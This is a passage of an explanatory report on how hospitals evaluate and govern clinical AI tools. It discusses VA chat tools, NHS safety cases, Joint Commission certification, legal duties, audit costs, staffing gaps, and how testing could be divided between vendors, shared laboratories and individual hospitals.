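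Recall counts understate the number of faults. Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if companies had labelled them as recalls, so they would have missed an error that a vendor corrected in a routine update. Both studies also stop in 2024, when the FDA's list had at least 400 fewer AI devices than the 1,357 that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted a year later.

### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

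The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system, and its Office of Inspector General (OIG) can demand internal documents and interview VA leaders. The OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general-purpose tools that staff may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA could not measure how much clinicians used them, but the inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising records.

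The VA was also piloting an ambient scribe, which it classed as "high-impact". That class requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. The VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact, even though staff were using them for much the same job. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

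The VA had classified the product instead of its use. Another hospital's governance committee could easily do the same by approving a chat tool as office software and never reviewing the notes doctors write with it. Local VA staff could also develop or acquire AI without formal approval from either of the two central AI teams.

The inspectors searched the VA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. If a drafted note omitted an allergy and the patient had a reaction, staff would probably have reported it as a medication error. The VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes, but had received no decision.

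In their review, the inspectors documented missing safeguards, but they did not measure the tools' error rates or identify an injured patient. Some VA leaders had deliberately chosen to move quickly, following a federal instruction to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. One wanted to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level".

In response to the inspection's first warning in January (VA OIG, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the VA added patient safety staff to the group that assesses AI and began planning an AI category for incident reports. After the full review in June, it promised to issue rules by April 2027 on the clinical use of chat tools, including testing before deployment.

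### Safety documents in the English NHS

England has two legal safety standards that must be met before a hospital uses a digital tool. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer assesses the product's risks and writes a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that the product is safe. Under DCB0160, each NHS organisation writes its own safety case for the way it will use the product. A clinician trained in digital safety must carry out the assessment. No central body checks whether this happens.

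In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 178 reported how many digital tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used by ten organisations counts as ten deployments, because each deployment needs its own safety case. Not every organisation answered every question, so the shares below do not add up to exactly 100%.

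| Safety cases held | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| NHS organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of tools had both documents. Thirteen organisations reported having both for every tool they used. The largest of these had 50 tools, so full compliance is possible for at least some mid-sized organisations.

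These figures cover all digital health tools, and the study does not report algorithms separately. Organisations also disagreed about what to count, with one trust listing three tools and another 1,115. Some said they assessed old systems only after a serious incident or at the next upgrade. One did not ask suppliers for the manufacturer's safety case during purchasing because it assumed they would provide it anyway.

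A tool without a safety case may still have been tested. Oskrochi and colleagues counted safety cases without judging their quality, so a completed one in their count doesn't prove that the tool was tested well. They warn that some organisations barely adapt a template or copy another organisation's safety case, and that the clinicians responsible typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of instruction.

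### Audits compared with surveys

These results look much worse than those of the AHA survey, in which most US hospitals with predictive models report testing most of them, but the two are not directly comparable. The English study covers a different country and many kinds of software, and it concerns a particular document. The AHA survey leaves out veterans' hospitals.

Some of the gap probably comes from what the questions required. An American chief information officer can answer "most" from a general impression that the hospital tests its models, even if it has no register of them, whereas an English trust had to count documents. Of the English organisations that replied, 25 gave no figures, in some cases because they had no central register of clinical systems.

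The English results are also self-reported, since nobody visited the trusts to inspect the files. They are a good reason to check whether American hospitals overstate their testing, but they don't show that it happens. An auditor could ask to see the test results from a random sample of hospitals that claim to have tested all their models.

### The Joint Commission's certification

The closest American equivalent is a voluntary certification from the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits hospitals. In September 2025 the Commission published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, test it on local data, and monitor it more often if it influences clinical decisions. It also recommends that hospitals report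 AI-related incidents confidentially to an independent organisation that can share the lessons without naming the hospital.

The certification followed in June 2026 and covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, staff training, and openness with patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the certification does not validate or certify individual products. A certified hospital can therefore still use an inaccurate sepsis score.

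Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, received the first certification in July. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes how the surveyor "traced" a tool, a method the Joint Commission also uses in ordinary hospital inspections:

1. The surveyor picks a tool from the health system's inventory.
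2. The health system produces everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data used to evaluate it, the implementation process and the risk rating.
3. The surveyor asks staff who use the tool how they use it, and whether it helps.

The third step is the best argument for the programme. A committee's file may state that nurses act on every alert when they have stopped opening them, and only a visit to the ward will reveal this. Staff often know little about their hospital's rules. Healthcare Dive cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which just 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. Tracing also requires an inventory, which many health systems need anyway. It brings in someone with no stake in the tool, which is an improvement on Advocate's system, where the leader responsible for a tool certifies that it is still working.

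A clean trace is stronger evidence when the surveyor examines more tools. If a tenth of a hospital's tools have no evaluation records and the surveyor picks five at random, the chance that all five have records is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If half the tools have no records, the chance falls to about 3%. Tracing a few tools can therefore expose a hospital that rarely evaluates anything, but will often miss a few neglected tools in an otherwise careful one.

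A surveyor also cannot trace a tool that is missing from the inventory. William Walders, the Joint Commission's digital chief, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals decide which tools their governance covers. He thought a washing machine with AI would not need review but a CT scanner probably would. A general-purpose chat tool is harder to classify than either, and the VA's leaders would probably have left theirs out.

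The Joint Commission avoided detailed requirements so that small hospitals could qualify, though it is unclear how many can afford the fee. The 2025 guidance, for example, sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, so a hospital could show a surveyor an evaluation of brain-bleed software based on only ten bleeds.

Nobody has yet shown that certified hospitals have safer algorithms. The programme is too new, and simply comparing certified hospitals with others would be misleading. Hackensack Meridian had run its governance process for four years before it applied, and certification took three weeks. If the first certified health systems have fewer failures, the reason may be that well-organised systems applied first. They might also report more incidents than others because their staff know how to report them.

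URAC, another accreditation body, has its own programme for health care AI. In *Under the Microscope*, Gaikwad (2026) describes the programme from the viewpoint of an organisation that went through it. Like Klein's account, this one comes from a participant, and successful applicants have little reason to criticise the process.

### Legal duties on hospitals in December 2026

Certification is optional, but some legal duties are not. Few of them say how a hospital should test an algorithm.

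| Rule | What it asks of a hospital | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US disclosure rule for records software | Nothing, since the duty falls on developers | Ends by 1 January 2027 |
| US non-discrimination rule | Look for tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits, and reduce the risk of discrimination | Duty began in May 2025 |
| US device reporting | Report certain deaths and injuries involving devices | In force |
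| EU AI Act, for AI in medical devices | Follow instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep logs | Not yet in force for most such devices |
| English standard DCB0160 | Write a safety case for each tool | In force, under review |

The American disclosure rule gave hospitals information to test algorithms against, though it did not require them to run tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of what developers had to disclose from January 2025, including who paid for a tool, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October, ends this requirement. Most of the new rule takes effect 60 days after publication and the rest on 1 January.

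ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification requirements for records software but removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still dropped the AI disclosures. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness among ONC's reasons. The disclosures had existed for less than a year when ONC made the proposal, so there had been little time to demonstrate their usefulness. A hospital that still wants the information can make it a condition of the contract.

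The non-discrimination rule comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to hospitals that receive federal money. They must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination. The October rule amends different regulations and does not change this duty, but it may make compliance harder, because a hospital needs to know a tool's inputs before it can look for those traits.

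The FDA's guidance on decision support affects hospitals mainly indirectly, by clarifying which software counts as a medical device and so falls under the device reporting rules. It does not tell hospitals how to test the software they buy.

The EU's AI Act classes hospitals that use AI as "deployers." Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Duties on such products were originally due to start in August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 in a package of amendments, which became law in 2026. The final law also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device rules already give equivalent protection.

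A European hospital can take on far heavier duties by adapting a general-purpose model. Khan and Saeed explain that an organisation that gives such a model a medical purpose can become its "provider", with a manufacturer's obligations, including risk management, technical documentation and data quality checks. A hospital could become a provider by turning an office chat tool into a patient triage system, even if it wrote no software.

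## Cost, staff and the hospitals that lack them

Certification and legal duties have little effect in a hospital where nobody can run the tests. Health systems seldom publish how much staff time their tests take, and the most detailed figures come from Stanford, which has far more data staff than most hospitals.

### What a local test costs

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, timed an audit of Epic's end-of-life score and a similar model that Stanford built itself. Both estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can discuss future care in time. The audit took 145 hours in primary care, 111 in hospital medicine and 88 in inpatient oncology, spread over eight to ten months. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that auditing the two models took 115 hours, but that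 was the average per department, and the total was 344.

The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years, so that it did not have to wait for deaths. Answering took clinicians only about seven hours per department. In two departments, the team sent chocolates to encourage replies, and organising this took 22 to 26 hours each time. In other studies, however, clinicians' answers to this question identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who later died, so the audit measured the models' agreement with doctors more than their accuracy.

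Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat audit would take 75 hours, because the code and slides already exist. Neither figure includes the cost of Stanford's research database, which already held patient records in a standard format. A hospital without such a database would have to build one first.

The other detailed figures come from a vendor. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the records company Canvas Medical tests its AI scribe. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing marking criteria for 823 cases. The paper's cost per set of criteria implies a rate of about $100 an hour, which puts the total at about $92,000. Running each new version through all the cases cost about $3,600 in computing. The median score rose from 83% to 95% between two versions, when newer language models became available.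 A vendor can spread these costs across its customers, while a hospital that built the same test would pay for it alone.

Health systems have published almost nothing on what monitoring costs per year. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as a recurring service and cites UW Health's weekly reviews as an example, but gives no cost. The table below is a rough estimate for a hypothetical hospital with one AI scribe and four other tools. The times for the weekly checks and the false alarms are guesses.

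| Task | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| Repeating an audit of four tools, 75 hours each | 300 |
| Grading 300 scribe notes, 10 minutes each | 50 |
| Checking run counts and missing inputs, one hour a week | 52 |
| Investigating seven false alarms from control charts, four hours each | 28 |
| Total | 430 |

This is about a quarter of a full-time job. Many small hospitals could pay for that, but would struggle to find someone who can extract records, do the statistics and discuss a false alarm with a nurse, and who wants to do it for eight hours a week.

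### What hospitals budget

The only recent budget figures come from a commercial survey. According to Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?*, the market research firm Black Book polled 182 hospital leaders in October and November 2025. The median respondent had allocated 4.2% of the 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8% in large health systems and 2.3% in small hospitals.

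These percentages understate the gap, because small hospitals also have smaller budgets. If a large system's budget were $10 million and a small hospital's $500,000, the shares would be $680,000 and $11,500. At $100 an hour, $11,500 would pay for one audit like Stanford's. But the published summary does not give the actual budgets, and respondents may have defined governance differently.

Only 22% of the leaders, and 15% of those at small hospitals, said they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days. Black Book also found that health systems with a governance council were twice as likely to see a return on their AI investment within a year. That is weak evidence for setting up a council, since well-run systems are more likely to have both. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends counting validation, monitoring and oversight as part of a tool's price, which would at least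 show a committee what it is agreeing to pay for when it signs a contract.

### The people needed

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of expertise that even a small site needs. The last column is an inference from the evidence in this section.

| Role | Job | Likely result if the role is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Keeps the work on schedule and coordinates the others | Approvals wait for the next meeting |
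| IT staff | Connect the tool and extract data | Nobody can retrieve past scores |
| Analysts | Measure performance and watch for drift | The hospital relies on the vendor's figures |
| Clinical champion | Judges whether the tool meets a need and wins staff over | Staff ignore the output |
| Senior sponsor | Sets priorities and provides money | Testing loses out to other work |

One person can fill several roles, and people from outside the hospital can fill some of them. Joyce and colleagues add that a hospital needs its own "technology owner" even for a tool bought from a vendor, and report that some health systems give the job to someone in IT.

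Small hospitals are most likely to lack analysts for this work. North Country Hospital in Vermont, a critical access hospital nearly two hours from the nearest major centre, has no data science department, innovation team or chief AI officer. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, describes the hospital's committee of clinicians, IT staff, compliance officers and others. Anyone who wants a tool fills in a request form, and the vendor answers a questionnaire about validation, bias testing and drift. The tool's business owner reports results to the committee, which reviews each tool every year and after major upgrades.

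This process can settle questions that need judgement more than data. For instance, the committee decided how patients should consent to an AI scribe. But Batchelder and Dale describe no test of a tool's accuracy on the hospital's own records, so a vendor could fill in the questionnaire honestly and still sell the hospital a tool that works badly there. Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article, which may explain its cheerful tone, though he and Dale are candid about what the hospital lacks.

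### The English chest-imaging programme

Money alone does not remove these obstacles. In 2023, NHS England set aside £21 million to help 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 imaging networks, introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied ten of the networks, three of them in depth, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025).

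| Stage | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | By November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied in depth |
| First use in patient care | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the tools | 66 in total | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

Eighteen months after the planned start, about a third of the trusts were still not using the software. The delay had several causes. Some rejected suppliers challenged the decisions, and the networks could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts. Trusts used different imaging systems, so engineers often had to connect the same product again at each one. Each trust also had its own approval forms, and many would not or could not accept another's. Some governance meetings were infrequent, and clinicians had little time to spare in winter. Trusts with a dedicated project manager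 made better progress, while elsewhere clinical staff did the work on top of their usual jobs.

Some teams tested the software on past images and ran it in "shadow mode" before go-live, but measuring its benefits was harder. The programme released money only after sites supplied baseline data, which seven of the ten networks struggled to produce quickly, often because they had to link records from separate systems. A hospital that can't link a scan to a later diagnosis will also have trouble counting the cancers its software missed.

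The ten networks chose products from only two suppliers, so one team could have tested each product's accuracy on a large shared set of scans, leaving the trusts to check their own connections and workflows. One network had already standardised its IT across trusts and avoided some of the repeated work. The delays prevented the evaluation from measuring costs or effects on patients. A later protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers both.

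A smaller British project had similar delays even with an experienced hospital helping. Since 2018, Oxford had used software that finds spinal fractures on CT scans, and it shared its documents with five other hospitals. Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, report that data-protection approval took 5 to 13 months. Four hospitals then took another 7 to 13 months to analyse their first scan, and the fifth withdrew. Each hospital required between one and nine forms, and only one form was common to all five. Each had one data-governance contact, often with no cover during holidays or illness. Most were large teaching hospitals, so smaller ones might well take longer.

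### How missing capacity leads to missed failures

A hospital without enough staff can miss a failing tool in several ways, and each makes the next more likely.

1. Nobody saves the scores. Even Stanford could not retrieve past scores from Epic's end-of-life model, so Lu and colleagues had to use the scores from a single day in each department. Without timestamped scores, a hospital cannot repeat Michigan's check of whether a sepsis model was ahead of the doctors.
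2. There are too few cases. In Stanford's oncology audit, Epic's model flagged 27% of the patients whom doctors considered likely to die, but none of 13 Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other". By a standard calculation, the true figure for those men could be as high as 25%. A smaller hospital might have had two or three such patients and noticed nothing.
3. Nobody can analyse the data. Without an analyst, the hospital relies on the vendor's summary, which may use a different definition of the disease or a different mix of patients.
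4. The contract gives the hospital no right to check. In Black Book's survey, 41% of leaders named limited vendor documentation as a barrier to audits. If the vendor refuses to release scores or announce updates, even a good analyst can do little.
5. Nobody is responsible after launch. *Hidden labor* cites interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum". In Black Book's survey, 33% of leaders said that ownership was unclear between IT, quality and compliance.

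For example, a rural hospital replaces a laboratory analyser, and blood results begin to reach its sepsis score an hour late. The score now flags half as many patients. Nurses notice that alerts are rarer and welcome the change. Doctors still find most of the sepsis themselves, and when they find a case late, they record a delayed diagnosis and don't mention the software. The vendor's dashboard shows that the tool is running. A count of missing inputs would have exposed the fault in a day, but the hospital had not assigned anyone to check.

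No published study has followed such a chain from start to finish, and the hospitals where it happens are the least able to document it. But each step has occurred somewhere, sometimes in well-equipped hospitals. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees can describe their checks before launch much more clearly than what happens 18 months later. It also says that reviews before launch exist "almost everywhere", which is an overstatement because many independent hospitals do not report testing most of their models.

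The vendor contract is the cheapest part of vetting to fix, because a hospital can negotiate it before hiring anyone. Black Book recommends audit rights in every vendor contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample clauses and a tiered approach for small health systems. But small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones, and audit rights are of little use to a hospital that can't afford an auditor.

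### Help from outside

Hospitals can already get several kinds of help, but there is much more evidence that these services exist than that they work.

Epic supplies open-source software called Seismometer, which hospitals can use to calculate sensitivity, specificity and similar measures on their own data. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) calls it a first step and notes that two academic groups contributed code. Such software could save much of the time that Stanford's team spent writing its own, but someone still has to decide which patients count as cases. Published evidence doesn't show whether hospitals that use Seismometer find more faults.

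Radiology has the most developed shared services. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes three from the American College of Radiology. AI-LAB helps departments evaluate models on their own images, Assess-AI monitors performance in use, and ARCH-AI is a quality assurance programme. A registry that collects results from many hospitals could in principle detect a fault like Aberdeen's much sooner, by showing that recall rates had jumped wherever a machine had the new software. But the paper doesn't report any faults that these services have caught.

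Support networks offer expert help as well as software. The Health AI Partnership, a group of health systems, companies and other organisations, began a pilot in 2024 with four community health centres and one community hospital. Each site picked its own tool. Two chose AI scribes, two chose products from their records vendor, and one chose an FDA-approved device. Experts from larger organisations hold office hours and monthly sessions for the sites. In October 2025, Gulamali and colleagues, many of whom belong to the partnership, reported that an independent evaluation was under way but had no results yet.

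The best evidence for this model comes from electronic records, which federally funded regional centres helped small practices adopt from 2010. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted them at least partly, compared with 58% of the others. Practices that already wanted electronic records were probably more likely to join, so the centres' own effect may have been smaller than this gap suggests. Adoption is also easier to achieve than good testing, since a practice can easily tell whether it has an electronic record but can run a sepsis score for years without knowing whether the score works.

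Shared testing laboratories remain mostly a proposal. In 2021, *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging* argued for designated centres that would test algorithms against national standards, because many hospitals could not do it themselves. Jain and colleagues want a national network of laboratories first, followed by software that hospitals can use on their own. The Stockholm comparison of brain-bleed products shows what such a laboratory could contribute, but the Stockholm team did not name the products that did badly, and a shared laboratory would need the right to do so.

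Larger systems already test algorithms for their smaller hospitals, probably the most common arrangement in the United States. This gives small hospitals access to analysts, but one hospital's results may not hold at another, as with the deterioration score at Yale New Haven. A head office can solve this by reporting each hospital's results separately, at little extra cost once it has written the code. Independent hospitals have no head office to test for them, and the English and Oxford experience suggests that borrowed documents save less time than one might expect.

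### Who should do the testing

*AI Governance*, from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a "flipped responsibility" in which the health system, instead of the vendor or regulator, is accountable for validation. People disagree about whether this division of labour is sensible.

The argument for local testing is that an algorithm's performance varies from one hospital to another. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, argued in 2024 that the only way to know whether an algorithm works is to validate it in the setting where it is used. In the same talk, reported in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), he said he did not know of "a single health system" in the country that could do this validation. He may have had a very high standard in mind, since several systems have published careful tests. But if even large systems fall short, most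 hospitals could not comply with a rule that required them all to test.

The first argument against local audits is that they waste effort. If each of the 731 hospitals using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model ran a 75-hour audit, the total would be about 55,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. One audit by each of the 95 organisations that run those hospitals would take about four years in total. Much of that work would only confirm what Epic had already reported, as the AUROC tests at four health systems mostly did. The vendor earns money from every customer and knows the product best, so it seems fair for the vendor to pay.

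One drawback of leaving testing to vendors is that they choose the cases and definitions used to judge their own products. Epic's first sepsis model looked good partly because of how the company defined the onset of sepsis. Regulators are more independent, but they would need money and a change of policy to take on the work.

Gulamali and colleagues raise a different objection, that if the law required local validation before small hospitals had any help with it, those hospitals would have to give up AI and their patients would lose its benefits. How much this matters depends on the tool. Patients would lose a real benefit if their hospital couldn't use a warning system that had reduced deaths in a large trial, but very little if it couldn't use a kidney alert that made no difference to patients in several trials. For most tools nobody knows which case applies, which weakens the argument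 but does not defeat it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues favour shared laboratories, but accept that only on-site evaluation can show how a tool works within a hospital's workflow. *From plug-and-play* supports local validation, but for broadly trained algorithms supplied by vendors. The practical problem is deciding who should do which checks, and the evidence from sepsis scores, scan readers and scribes suggests the following division.

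| Check | Who can do it | What remains for each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the vendor's evidence and security | One reviewer for many hospitals | Deciding whether the evidence fits its patients |
| Accuracy of each new version | A laboratory or the vendor, on a shared test set | A small check on recent local cases |
| Accuracy in small patient groups | A registry or group of hospitals | Supplying accurate records |
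| Effect of scanner models and their software | A registry | Reporting its own scanner updates |
| Effect on patients' health | A large trial in several health systems | Checking that its own staff respond in a similar way |
| Alert threshold | Nobody else, though others can supply the method | All of it |
| Missing or late data | Nobody else, though vendors can supply the software | All of it |
| Whether staff see, trust and use the output | Nobody else | All of it |

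Pooling makes some of these checks better as well as cheaper. For example, 50 hospitals together could collect enough sepsis cases in a few months to test for racial bias. They would still need to compare sites, because the average across all 50 can look acceptable even if the tool fails at two of them.

The last two checks in the table need the least statistical skill. An IT technician can count missing blood results, and a nurse manager can ask ward staff whether anyone opens the alerts. Some tests of text tools are just as simple. A team at Mass General Brigham testing an application for genetic counsellors asked it the same question several times in a short period and got different results, according to KFF Health News. A small hospital could repeat that test in an afternoon. Setting an alert threshold is harder, because the hospital needs stored scores and known outcomes. A hospital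 without an analyst would have to borrow one, but could keep the threshold until the vendor changed the model or the hospital changed its equipment, patients or way of working.
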